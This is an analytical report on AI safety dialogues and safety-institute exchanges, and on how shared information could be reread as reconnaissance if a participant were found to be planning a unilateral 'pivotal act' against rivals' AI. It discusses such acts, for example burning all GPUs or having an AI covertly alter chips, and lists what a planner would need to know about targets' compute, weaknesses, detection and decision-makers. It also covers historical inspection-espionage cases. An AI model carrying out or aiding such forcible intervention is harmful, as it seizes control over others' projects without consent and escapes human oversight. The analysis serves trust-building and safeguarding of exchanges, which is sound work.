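# Which information shared in AI safety dialogues and institute exchanges could be reread as reconnaissance

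## What AI safety exchanges share, and what an exposed plan would change

AI safety exchanges are the meetings, joint tests and working arrangements through which scientists, governments and AI companies share what they know about the dangers of advanced AI. Much of this information is technical, such as how to run evaluations (structured tests of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves) and what participants found through red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do). Participants also compare views on capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which a developer or government has said it will act, and on compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models.

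People share these things on the understanding that the listener wants them for safety. That understanding would be badly damaged if one participant turned out to have been secretly planning a unilateral AI intervention, which means using a powerful AI system, without others' consent, to stop rivals from building or using theirs. Everyone who had confided in that participant would go back over what they had said, and might reread some of those exchanges as reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target in preparation for action against it.

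No such AI plan has become public. The exchanges are fairly well documented, but any account of how people would reread them is inference.

### The channels

Diplomats classify these contacts by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, Track II talks are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks are unofficial talks that some officials attend.

The scientists' dialogues are nominally Track II. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* began near Oxford in October 2023, when the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang brought together colleagues from China and the West. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and, in July 2025, Shanghai. One of the published statements proposed red lines, meaning thresholds that no AI system should cross. Most of the signatories are academics, but they also include a researcher at the American developer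 Anthropic, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of Singapore's safety institute. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company executives after their own discussions.

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers to keep confidential who said what, for example under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it. (Heide directs the Safe AI Forum, which hosts the scientists' series.) Because participants might leak technical insights to rivals, the paper also suggests guidelines against sharing technical specifics and a focus on conceptual questions. These two suggestions protect know-how for building AI, but they do less to protect what someone preparing to act against a rival would want, such as how far along the rival is or who would decide on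 its response, because that can come up in a conceptual discussion.

Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI, although several have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and America's is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institutes' joint forum, formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at the end of 2025. The UK government announced at the same time that Britain would coordinate it. China is not in the network, which has ten members according to UK AISI (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

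Members run joint tests, in which several institutes put a model through the same evaluation and compare their methods. They may also compare elicitation, the prompts, tools and settings that draw out a model's best performance. Exchanges extend beyond the ten members. UK AISI says the network's 2025 San Diego meeting included technical exchanges with researchers and industry. Members don't claim to set aside their national interests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said that in the network's discussions CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". Openly declaring such an interest is ordinary diplomacy and differs from concealing a plan.

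Developers also work with institutes one to one. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have given the British and American institutes access to models before release so that government testers could look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The company supplies most of the sensitive material. The institute sends back its findings, and the public usually sees a summary.

The official talks between the United States and China are Track I. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the two presidents discussed a dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, and in September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as established. Later that month the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Outsiders know about these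 talks mostly from officials' remarks. For example, after the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent announced what the presidents had agreed about military AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| Channel | Who takes part | Is the output public? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' dialogues | Chinese and Western scientists, governance experts, some company staff; officials at side meetings | Statements and short summaries are; the discussions are not |
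| Institutes' network and joint tests | Institutes of nine countries and the EU, without China | Reports of joint tests are; much of the working exchange is not |
| Developers' work with institutes | AI companies and government testers, chiefly American and British | In part, usually as a summary of findings |
| US-China official talks | The two governments | Only what officials announce |

### The pivotal act

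The most developed thinking about unilateral AI intervention comes from writing on AI safety, which calls it a pivotal act, meaning a single decisive intervention to end the danger from others' unsafe AI. *Pivotal act*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, for which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the material, defines the term more broadly, as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The threshold is deliberately high, so that the term doesn't cover all useful work, and even curing cancer does not qualify. A limited AI that prevented all hostile superintelligences from arising would qualify, even if it did so only for a time. So would a large enough increase in human intelligence, although it attacks nobody. The acts relevant to reconnaissance are those aimed at other people's AI projects.

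Yudkowsky argues for such an act on the grounds that the technology will spread. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so within a couple of years after the leading project can build an AI capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to as well. If the leader builds something safe and then stops, a less careful project will still cause the disaster. A weak AI would be easier to make safe but could not stop the other projects. He concludes that the leader has to use a system powerful enough to take one very large action that prevents everyone else from building an unsafe one.

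Yudkowsky's usual example of the very large thing is "burn all GPUs" (the chips on which most AI runs). He does not recommend doing it, but uses it as a stand-in that slightly overestimates how much power the real act would take. He chose an example he could disown because he thinks every real candidate is too far outside acceptable public debate. Someone who accepted this reasoning and meant to act on it would therefore have little reason to say so, which is partly why it is sensible to imagine a hidden plan.

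People still discuss the idea. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a forum post written after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, mentions a later variant in which an AI subtly alters the world's chips so that nobody can train on them. The post objects that both versions focus on hardware and neglect people and power structures, since people who lose their chips can build new ones. If that is right, a competent planner would want to know about institutions as well as machines, and could learn about them from conversations about governance.

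The best-known objection to this approach is that the intention would do harm before anyone acted on it. Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, considered an institution that plans to use advanced AI to shut down all other advanced AI projects by force. "Force" here includes hacking into competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running mass media campaigns to have them closed by legal means, and making threats. Critch predicted that staff willing to work on this would distrust outsiders and, in time, one another. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them. Competitors who learned of the intention would fear for their property and physical safety, and would race harder and take more risks.

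Critch also argued that even if other projects are dangerous, the leading developer need not stop them alone. Well before it has the decisive system, a company will probably have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate. Critch did not object to humanity having emergency means of destroying hardware, only to AI developers planning them. A commenter on the post replied that people who favour pivotal acts have considered regulation but are far more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The main disagreement seems to be about politics more than about AI.

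Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposed that many people and institutions bring about the change through many separate acts, even though coordinating them takes extra effort. This approach needs exchanges much like those held now, because outsiders cannot act on evidence they haven't seen. Exposure of a plan for a pivotal act would damage the present exchanges.

### If a plan came to light

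Suppose leaked documents or a former employee show that an actor in one of these exchanges had been preparing to disable everyone else's advanced AI. The actor might be a government, a developer, an institute, or a small group inside one of them whose colleagues knew nothing. It might be Chinese, American or neither. Critch wrote in 2022 that the leading developers did not seem to favor such a plan, but that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously did, and many more whose jokes about melting the chip factories were hard to interpret. Real evidence could be just as hard to interpret, with old jokes mixed in among the planning documents, but this scenario assumes that the preparation was genuine.

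A forcible pivotal act has many more targets than most espionage, which is aimed at adversaries and occasionally at friends. It fails if a single project survives to build the dangerous system, so the planner has to consider allies and business partners as well as rivals. Any of them might reread past exchanges as reconnaissance.

A foreign government would probably begin by examining the people involved in the exchanges. If the planner had links to a scientists' dialogue, officials in Beijing could ask what visiting experts had heard from Chinese executives and civil servants in meetings after the formal sessions. If the planner were Chinese, officials in Washington could ask the same about American participants. The Chatham House Rule would make these questions harder to answer, because the confidentiality that helped people speak freely may also have left no record of who asked what, and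 so no evidence to clear someone who asked in good faith.

An allied institute would be more concerned about test results than about loose talk. One of its worries would be unintended capabilities disclosure, which means revealing, against a government's wishes, how strong a country's or developer's offensive or dual-use (civilian and military) AI is. The institute might have accepted some disclosure to an ally in exchange for better testing, but it would not have agreed to help that ally work out which projects were close enough to need stopping. A competing developer would have a stronger version of the same complaint, since it may have let government testers probe its models for weaknesses that it would never have shown to another company.

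### Which way the information went

A target can reread an item as reconnaissance only if the item passed from the target to the planner, which rules out much of what people say in an exchange. Information the planner gave the target may instead look like deception, which is a different charge and rests on different facts.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they do so and an American planner is later exposed, Chinese officials could reread the information China supplied as American reconnaissance. The information the Americans supplied would at most look like deception, perhaps an attempt to appear open while preparing to attack. If the planner were Chinese, these interpretations would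 be reversed, even though the documents would be the same.

In a complaint about reconnaissance, the information is harmful because it is accurate, and the objection is to why the receiver wanted it. Deception means that the speaker said something false, or something true but chosen to mislead, and the harm comes from what the listeners then did. They may have put off building a defence. They may also have shared confidences in return, in which case the deception helped the reconnaissance and one conversation could lead to both charges.

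Some arrangements pass information mostly in one direction. A verification mechanism is a technical way to check a claim about an AI system or data centre, for example that its operator is keeping to an agreed limit. It gives the inspector information about the inspected party. An incident channel can give both sides information about each other within an hour. A government that reports an AI agent out of control reveals a failure, and the reply reveals something about how quickly the other side can react. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that such a channel would last only if the two sides protected sensitive information well enough. That concern would apply even if neither side had a hidden plan.

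Information also travels indirectly. A developer might tell its national institute about a weakness, the institute might describe the general problem to network partners, and one of those partners might employ the planner. To the developer, the information would still have gone from target to planner, even though everyone who passed it on was honest.

So the direction of flow determines which accusation is possible, but not how serious it is. That depends on the item's usefulness, meaning how much it would have helped someone carry out the intervention, and on its weight as evidence, meaning how strongly a request for it suggests, in hindsight, that the asker had a hidden purpose. An item can be high on one and low on the other. A planner might press hard for a figure that turns out to be worthless, or learn something valuable from a talk it had not requested.

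## How to judge whether a shared item could have served a hidden plan

Two published guides help organisers and governments decide what rivals can safely tell one another about AI safety. They go through AI topics one by one and give reasons, so they are a good starting point. However, neither was written with the exposure of a hidden plan in mind, and some items they rate as fairly safe are ones a planner would want.

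### What experts can discuss

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked for subjects that American and Chinese experts could discuss without leaking sensitive information. They considered two kinds of leak, unintended disclosure of capabilities and proliferation, which is the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with stronger offensive or dual-use capabilities. Their test for most topics is whether people can have a useful discussion without drawing on non-public information.

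| Theme | Lower-risk topics | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own governance | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and red-teaming; frameworks that tie precautions to capability levels | Non-public information or much technical detail |
| National rules | Lessons from regulation; which risks a country can handle alone | Which risks are most urgent; what governments intend |
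| International rules | Which risks need joint action; new institutions; red lines | Results from unreleased systems |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Publication norms; bodies modelled on nuclear ones; sharing AI's benefits | Exploitable details, such as how developers secure their models |
| Safety risks | Routes to accidents or misuse; what published research implies | Problems seen in unreleased systems |
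| Technical safety methods | Safe interaction between AI systems; systems that avoid seeking power; spotting abnormal behaviour | Methods that also make AI more useful; details of particular systems |
| Model evaluations | Rules for rigorous testing; tests of whether a model could evade human oversight | Tests for offensive abilities, such as weapons knowledge |

Guest and Williams describe two ways participants in a dialogue could disclose capabilities. Participants might do so on purpose, perhaps because they believe openness builds trust. They might also do so by accident, because some subjects, such as which research areas a country is investing in, are hard to discuss without revealing capabilities.

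Accidental disclosures can sound harmless. If someone mentions that a developer has begun red-teaming for a particular dangerous ability, listeners may conclude that its models could plausibly have that ability. Mentioning a sudden increase in precautions, which outsiders might not otherwise notice, suggests something similar. Participants who keep stressing AI-designed bioweapons may give the impression that they have seen progress in that area. Even advice on running evaluations can be revealing if it applies only to systems above a certain capability level, because whoever gives it presumably has such a system. Guest and Williams caution that these conclusions may be wrong. Claims made in conversation are hard to check, and a participant might exaggerate a secret project.

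Shared information can harm national security in three ways. A rival that knows a country's strengths can plan around them, for example by investing in more sophisticated cyber offence. A rival that learns of a weakness, such as unreliable AI in critical infrastructure, can target it. A rival that is less uncertain about a country's military AI may act more boldly. Someone planning a unilateral intervention could benefit in all three ways.

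Guest and Williams consider only leaks that result from topics on the agenda. They set aside whether attending a dialogue makes participants more vulnerable to espionage, and say they would welcome work on it. This limit is reasonable for advice about agendas, but it excludes much of what someone with a hidden plan would do, such as asking questions over dinner.

Guest and colleagues argued in 2023 that organisers should not overstate the risk of leaking technical insights, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it, and those who think sharing is wrong will presumably be careful at a dialogue too. This argument is less convincing for reconnaissance. Researchers don't write conference papers about which official would take charge in an emergency, and those who guard technical secrets well may not think of that as a secret.

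### What rivals can work on together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered joint technical work and named four risks:

- It could advance the most powerful AI systems generally, including their harmful abilities.
- It could help one rival gain on another.
- It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. For example, researchers estimating the damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure may need to know that infrastructure in depth.
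- It could give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm, such as by putting a backdoor (a hidden way in) into a shared system.

They then assessed four areas against these risks. They judged cooperation easier on verification mechanisms and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but did not advise rivals to avoid the harder two.

Verification is less likely to serve a hidden plan because it mostly checks a claim that someone has already made. A method for confirming how much compute a developer used to train a model probably won't help anyone build a better model. The parties can also agree in advance on how much an inspector may see. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries may fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A partner could still hide a backdoor in a jointly developed mechanism to fake compliance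 later. The paper suggests developing such mechanisms in the open and paying people to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They are easier to cooperate on because they generally record what all parties already know, and because writing them doesn't require access to anyone else's AI systems. The risk rises if a protocol goes into detail about national security. States and companies also often use international standards to advance their own interests.

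Infrastructure includes shared computing clusters and software for safety research. It has many uses, so a partner could use a cluster meant for safety experiments to develop something harmful. A partner could also tamper with the cluster. Building on a country's existing infrastructure may also reveal sensitive details about it. Bucknall and colleagues consider some infrastructure less risky, and they think general testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect probably doesn't expose such details.

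Evaluations rarely advance the technology directly, but they often depend on elicitation techniques, which can also improve a model in ordinary use. The prompt "think step by step" at first raised scores on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products. A numerical test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress. Tests of cyber-offensive skill may require sensitive information, and joint tests may require access to the models themselves. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content carries much less risk.

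A ranking based on usefulness to a hidden plan might look quite different. Verification ranks well here largely because it adds little to anyone's ability to build AI, but Bucknall and colleagues also note that inspectors in data centres could learn about the hardware, its vulnerabilities and the security systems around it. Someone who wanted to disable the data centre would probably find that more useful than a better prompt.

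### What the guides leave out

Both guides judge an item at the time someone shares it, and largely by what it would help the receiver build. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) has a similar emphasis. It compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, and warns that they could help Chinese organisations drive faster. Its historical example is the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. When deciding whether to share it, American policymakers considered what the receiver could do with the technology. They hesitated to share it with Pakistan because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. But the United States had shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, partly because, as Bucknall and colleagues explain, the early devices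 were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive weapons information.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that competitors share safety advances that offer little competitive edge, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. That makes sense for competitors who want to build better products, but an item that offers no competitive edge could still help someone planning to stop everyone else's AI. Such a planner probably has, or expects to have, the most powerful system already, and wants to know about the others' projects and defences.

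Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar problem of hindsight in a footnote: precautions may seem sufficient while nobody regards a technology as sensitive, but no longer be sufficient once its security risks are clearer, as happened with nuclear research. There, people learned more about the technology, but when a hidden plan comes to light, they learn about the person they were talking to, and the shared item may be no more sensitive than before.

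The closest thing to a warning about rereading is Guest and colleagues' advice that facilitators, who chair and support discussions, should be open about why they took the role, because trust suffers if participants later discover motives they didn't expect. The advice comes from handbooks on resolving violent conflict, and Guest and colleagues were unsure how far it applied to AI. It also doesn't cover which past conversations would cause the most concern.

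Another common precaution is to share the most detail with the most trusted people. At the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants favoured sharing general insights about AI risks widely while reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes similar levels for what companies tell outside evaluators about their safeguards, from a general list to details such as the exact thresholds of filters and the internal values of the programs that detect harmful requests. Sharing by trust is a good defence against careless people and known opponents, but it fails badly if the planner works inside a trusted body and so receives the most sensitive items.

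### What an intervention would need to know

A better test for this purpose begins with the intervention itself. The planner has to choose targets, reach whatever they depend on, and finish before anyone can stop the attempt. That gives six broad information needs:

1. Who is close to a decisive capability, meaning a system so powerful that the planner could no longer stop its owner. This determines the targets and how much time is left. Remarks about new red-teaming or sudden precautions are the sort of hint that would help.
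2. Where the compute is and how its owners protect it. The location of a large data centre is often public, but its security arrangements usually aren't.
3. Which systems are weak. Red-team findings bear on this most directly, along with studies of how AI could damage a country's infrastructure.
4. What the target can detect. An intervention that the target notices early is more likely to fail.
5. When the target would respond. Capability thresholds offer a hint, although the response to an attack might be quite different.
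6. Who decides. The planner would want to know who could order a response, and whether that person would have to consult others first.

Some of these needs come up under topics that Guest and Williams list as lower-risk. A topic can pose little risk of proliferation and still be relevant to a planner. Methods for spotting abnormal behaviour in AI systems, for example, are on the list because they act as a safeguard and do little to improve performance. But knowing what a developer counts as abnormal could also help a planner guess what it would fail to notice. Red lines and frameworks for precautions could help indicate when a target would respond, and even a comparison of countries with one AI regulator and countries with several gives some indication of who decides. Recommending these topics was still reasonable, since general discussion of them reveals little, and Guest and Williams warn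 that details of particular systems could disclose capabilities.

How much each need matters depends on the intervention. A campaign to close competitors by legal means, one of the methods Critch listed, would depend heavily on knowing who decides and very little on knowing how a data centre is guarded. Someone who could burn all GPUs wouldn't need to know which project was ahead, because the act would stop all of them. An AI powerful enough for the most extreme plans could probably find out much of this without help from dialogue participants. Shared information would matter most to a planner whose system was strong but not overwhelming, and who therefore had to choose targets and timing carefully.

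A secret plan is also not the only reason to want this information. Ordinary intelligence agencies would want most of it, and some strategists openly propose sabotaging rivals' AI projects as state policy. If an item is relevant to the list, that is a reason to ask how useful it would have been, but it doesn't show that whoever asked for it was a spy.

### Usefulness and weight as evidence

A shared item's usefulness depends on how much more the planner could have done with it than without it. If the same information was already on a company's website, the exchange added almost nothing. Age also matters, since a description of last year's defences may be worthless after an upgrade. This judgement doesn't depend on the planner's intentions or how the information came out.

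A request is evidence of a hidden plan only to the extent that someone with such a plan was more likely to make it than an honest colleague in the same role. For example, a tester at a safety institute might ask a developer where its model's safeguards fail. The answer could be very useful to someone with a hidden plan, but the request is weak evidence of one, because finding such failures is the tester's job and any competent tester would ask.

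Suppose that a visiting scientist at a discussion of red lines asks which engineers will be on duty at a particular data centre over the New Year holiday. The company then changes its rota, which makes the answer useless. The request would still look suspicious in hindsight because it has so little to do with red lines. It would look much less suspicious from an official who was setting up a channel for urgent AI incidents and needed to know whom to call. Anyone judging the question later would need to know who asked it and in what setting, but the Chatham House Rule tends to keep that information out of the record.

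### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how exposure could change the way people see a question without changing the question's weight. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies two numbers:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Here, it says how much likelier a spy is to ask the question than an honest colleague. ("Spy" is shorthand for anyone with the hidden purpose.)

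The numbers in this example are invented. Before any plan comes to light, a careful observer puts the chance that a given participant has a hidden purpose at 2%. The observer raises this to 30% after a plan is exposed at the participant's institution. If 25% of spies would ask a certain question, compared with 5% of honest colleagues, a spy is five times as likely to ask it.

Of 1,000 hypothetical participants in this position before the exposure, 20 are spies and 980 are honest. Five of the spies and 49 of the honest participants ask the question, so 5 of the 54 people who ask are spies, or about 9%. After the exposure, the observer's 30% corresponds to 300 spies and 700 honest participants. Seventy-five of the spies and 35 of the honest participants ask, so 75 of the 110 people who ask are spies, or about 68%.

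| What the observer knows about the participant | Chance of a hidden purpose before exposure | Chance after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any question | 2% | 30% |
| Asked a question that spies and honest colleagues are equally likely to ask | 2% | 30% |
| Asked a question that spies are five times likelier to ask | About 9% | About 68% |

The likelihood ratio is five in both periods. Before the exposure, more than nine in ten people who asked the question were honest, so the observer could reasonably ignore it. Afterwards, the same question makes a hidden purpose more likely than not. An honest record can therefore become incriminating without any new fact about what the person said.

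A question that both groups are equally likely to ask should make no difference in either period, but people might still hold it against the participant. They would see a routine request for test results from someone they now suspect and conclude that the request was suspicious, even though the whole increase from 2% to 30% came from the exposure.

The likelihood ratio is the hardest number to estimate. Investigators who have just read a secret plan will find it easy to imagine why a spy asked something, and may forget how many honest people ask the same thing. A competent spy might also avoid an odd question because it would attract attention. If so, the question is less incriminating than it looks. Past disputes, including those over weapons inspectors in Iraq and Iran, are some guide to what honest experts ask at work, but they involved different technologies and people.

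The ratios for several questions can be multiplied together only if the questions are independent, and questions from one person rarely are. Two independent questions with a ratio of five each would have a combined ratio of 25, which would raise the 2% to about 34% and the 30% to about 91%. But a specialist in hardware security will naturally ask several questions about hardware security, and an investigator who treats each as separate evidence could build a strong case against someone who was only doing their job.

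An item's weight as evidence also matters less for the planner than for the planner's colleagues. If documents prove that someone was preparing an intervention, nobody needs that person's old questions to establish a hidden purpose. The target would mainly want to know what the planner had learned, and so would look at how useful the information was. Colleagues may have known nothing about the plan, and their past questions might be all that anyone has to judge them by.

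## Exchanges later seen as spying in Iraq, Iran and US-Chinese nuclear research

Nobody has yet had to reread AI safety exchanges after a plan was exposed, but governments have reread exchanges about weapons in a similar way. In Iraq in the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used a United Nations inspection body as cover. In 2025, Iran accused the UN's nuclear inspectors of spying for Israel, which remains unproven. In 1999, a committee of the US Congress described visits by Chinese scientists to American nuclear laboratories as intelligence gathering. Scholars at Stanford disputed that description.

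### Iraq: inspectors as cover

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with everything except the nuclear programme, which it left to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reports that more than 7,000 inspectors served UNSCOM over seven years. National governments lent and paid most of the staff. Iraq had to admit the inspectors under the terms of the ceasefire, whereas scientists take part in AI dialogues willingly.

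UNSCOM monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites by camera. At first the cameras recorded onto magnetic tape, which inspectors drove out to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the Americans who built and maintained those stations were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas inside them to pick up microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These signals travel in a narrow beam between hilltops, so they are hard to intercept from an aircraft or satellite but much easier to intercept from a well-placed ground station.

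UNSCOM had not authorised this eavesdropping and gained nothing from it. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops. American officials said they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought the stakes were high and discovery unlikely. They also wanted their own source in case UNSCOM changed how it worked.

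Gellman relied on documents and on officials who spoke anonymously. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, found the story hard to believe because Iraqi agents were always taking the stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. US government spokesmen would not discuss the details but stopped repeating their earlier categorical denials.

Some people had become suspicious well before the story came out. UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained bursts of radio traffic when American spy planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be running an eavesdropping operation from the UN's offices. Britain intercepted that message and in May 1997 asked the US National Security Agency (NSA) for an explanation, but the NSA gave none, according to Gellman's sources.

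UNSCOM did know about a separate eavesdropping operation. In 1995 one of its inspectors, the former US marine Scott Ritter, proposed that teams carry commercial radio scanners to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. Ekeus approved the idea in 1996. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) describes how inspectors recorded messages warning weapons sites that a team was on its way, then gave the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States to decode. The units that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for news of the weapons also learned about his security. Ekeus told members of the Security Council about this overlap in early 1997.

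In March 1998, the United States replaced the scanners with automatic equipment that sent intercepts to the NSA, and it allowed only UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy to see the results. This gave one government control over what the operation produced, though UNSCOM had agreed to it two years earlier to support its own inspections. American officials said they passed on everything relevant and kept the rest, which had proved "of scant value" against the Iraqi government, but UNSCOM could not check this. According to Ritter, quoted by Vest and Madsen (1999), Britain withdrew its staff from the operation because the Americans refused to explain how they would use the data. Ritter had resigned in anger by then and was hardly neutral, but the complaint is plausible.

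### Did inspection data choose the targets?

On 16 December 1998, the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes on Iraq, known as Operation Desert Fox. Officially, the strikes were meant to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes and its ability to threaten its neighbours. The military analyst William Arkin (1999) obtained the list of 100 targets and reported in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* that only 13 were weapons or missile facilities. Another 35 belonged to Iraq's air defences, and three were Republican Guard bases in the south. The remaining 49 were part of the regime itself, including palaces, secret police buildings and the barracks of Saddam Hussein's guards.

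Arkin wrote that UNSCOM's folders for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used to attack them. That would explain the precision of the list, which included separate battalion barracks within one large complex and offices that American planners had not known about in 1991. The general in charge had also insisted on bombing only sites his staff had identified with high certainty, and detailed inspection records are a good way to meet that standard.

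*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials described what they learned through UNSCOM as a by-product of the inspections. Butler categorically denied that UNSCOM had spied for the United States. Arkin's account rests on the list and on conversations with almost a dozen officers and analysts. It is good evidence that inspection data helped the planners, but it isn't evidence that inspectors compiled the folders for that purpose. Inspectors needed to know exactly which buildings to visit, and the people choosing targets needed the same information.

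The American engineer who designed the relays had made repeated "maintenance" trips to Iraq and told UNSCOM so little about them that its director of operations clashed with him. Before the stories came out, this might have seemed like an ordinary disagreement. Iraq had said for years that hostile governments were using inspectors as spies, while Washington and UNSCOM said intrusive methods were necessary because Iraq was hiding weapons. Gellman concluded that both claims seemed to be true.

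Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's staff left just before the strikes, so the stories did not end the inspections. But they made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, and Russia wanted the Security Council to abolish the commission, Springer reported that spring in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Butler, Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all worried that the charges would make other arms control agreements harder to verify.

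### How UNMOVIC tried to prevent a repeat

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. The United Nations' *Report of the First Panel* (1999), produced by experts, had already called for a clear UN identity, more staff on the UN's own payroll, independently bought equipment and a ban on using the monitoring system for other purposes. The new commission's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) turned much of this advice into rules.

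| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | National governments lent and paid most of them | The UN employs most of them, and they may not take instructions from any government |
| Equipment | American technicians built and maintained some of it | UNMOVIC's own technical division installs and maintains all of it |
| Receiving intelligence | From 1998, Washington decided who could see the intercepts | Only the chairman and one office receive it from governments |
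| Returning intelligence | Inspectors gave recordings to national agencies, and the NSA later collected intercepts directly | Intelligence flows only from governments to UNMOVIC |

These rules match what had gone wrong quite closely. Under the plan, a foreign technician could no longer look after a relay station on another government's behalf, and no agency could offer help in return for a share of the results. However, the chairman could still accept government-paid experts in special circumstances. UNMOVIC could also discuss with governments what information would help it, which might reveal something about where inspectors planned to look. An employment contract also cannot stop someone from secretly working for a government.

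The reforms did not quickly persuade Iraq, which wanted more certainty about when sanctions would end and refused to accept the resolution that created UNMOVIC. Inspectors did not return until late 2002.

### Iran: an unproven charge

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Countries send it accounts of their material and descriptions of their facilities, and its inspectors visit to check them. On 13 June 2025, Israel began a 12-day war with Iran in which it and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA said that a few days before the war, its inspectors had verified Iran's stock of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% suitable for a bomb.

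Some of Iran's complaints against the agency were about politics rather than spying. In late June, foreign minister Abbas Araghchi accused its director general, Rafael Grossi, of facilitating the strikes, as Iran International reported in *Iran accuses IAEA chief of enabling strikes on nuclear sites* (2025). Araghchi argued that Grossi had helped bring about a politically motivated resolution against Iran, which the agency's board adopted the day before the attacks. Reporting to the board is part of the director general's job, and even an unfair report that gave Israel a pretext would be different from passing on secrets.

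In July, Ebrahim Rasouli, an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament, made a more serious allegation. He claimed that Grossi had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists and that inspectors had spied on nuclear facilities, according to Shafaq News in *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). Israel had killed several scientists during the war, so a list of names would have been very useful to it. Rasouli's reported remarks included no evidence. Israel has its own capable intelligence services, and Iran's main enrichment sites had been public knowledge for years.

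Iran and the agency each accused the other of abusing the inspections to collect information. On 9 June, just before the war, Grossi said that Iran had secretly obtained and analysed confidential IAEA documents some years earlier, and the agency said it had "conclusive evidence" (Shafaq News, *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*, 2025).

The IAEA reports some of its inspectors' findings to its member states, which include Israel and the United States, so both could learn about Iran's nuclear programme without a leak. Iran accepted this reporting when it was routine, but it is harder to accept once some of the governments that receive the reports have bombed the sites described in them.

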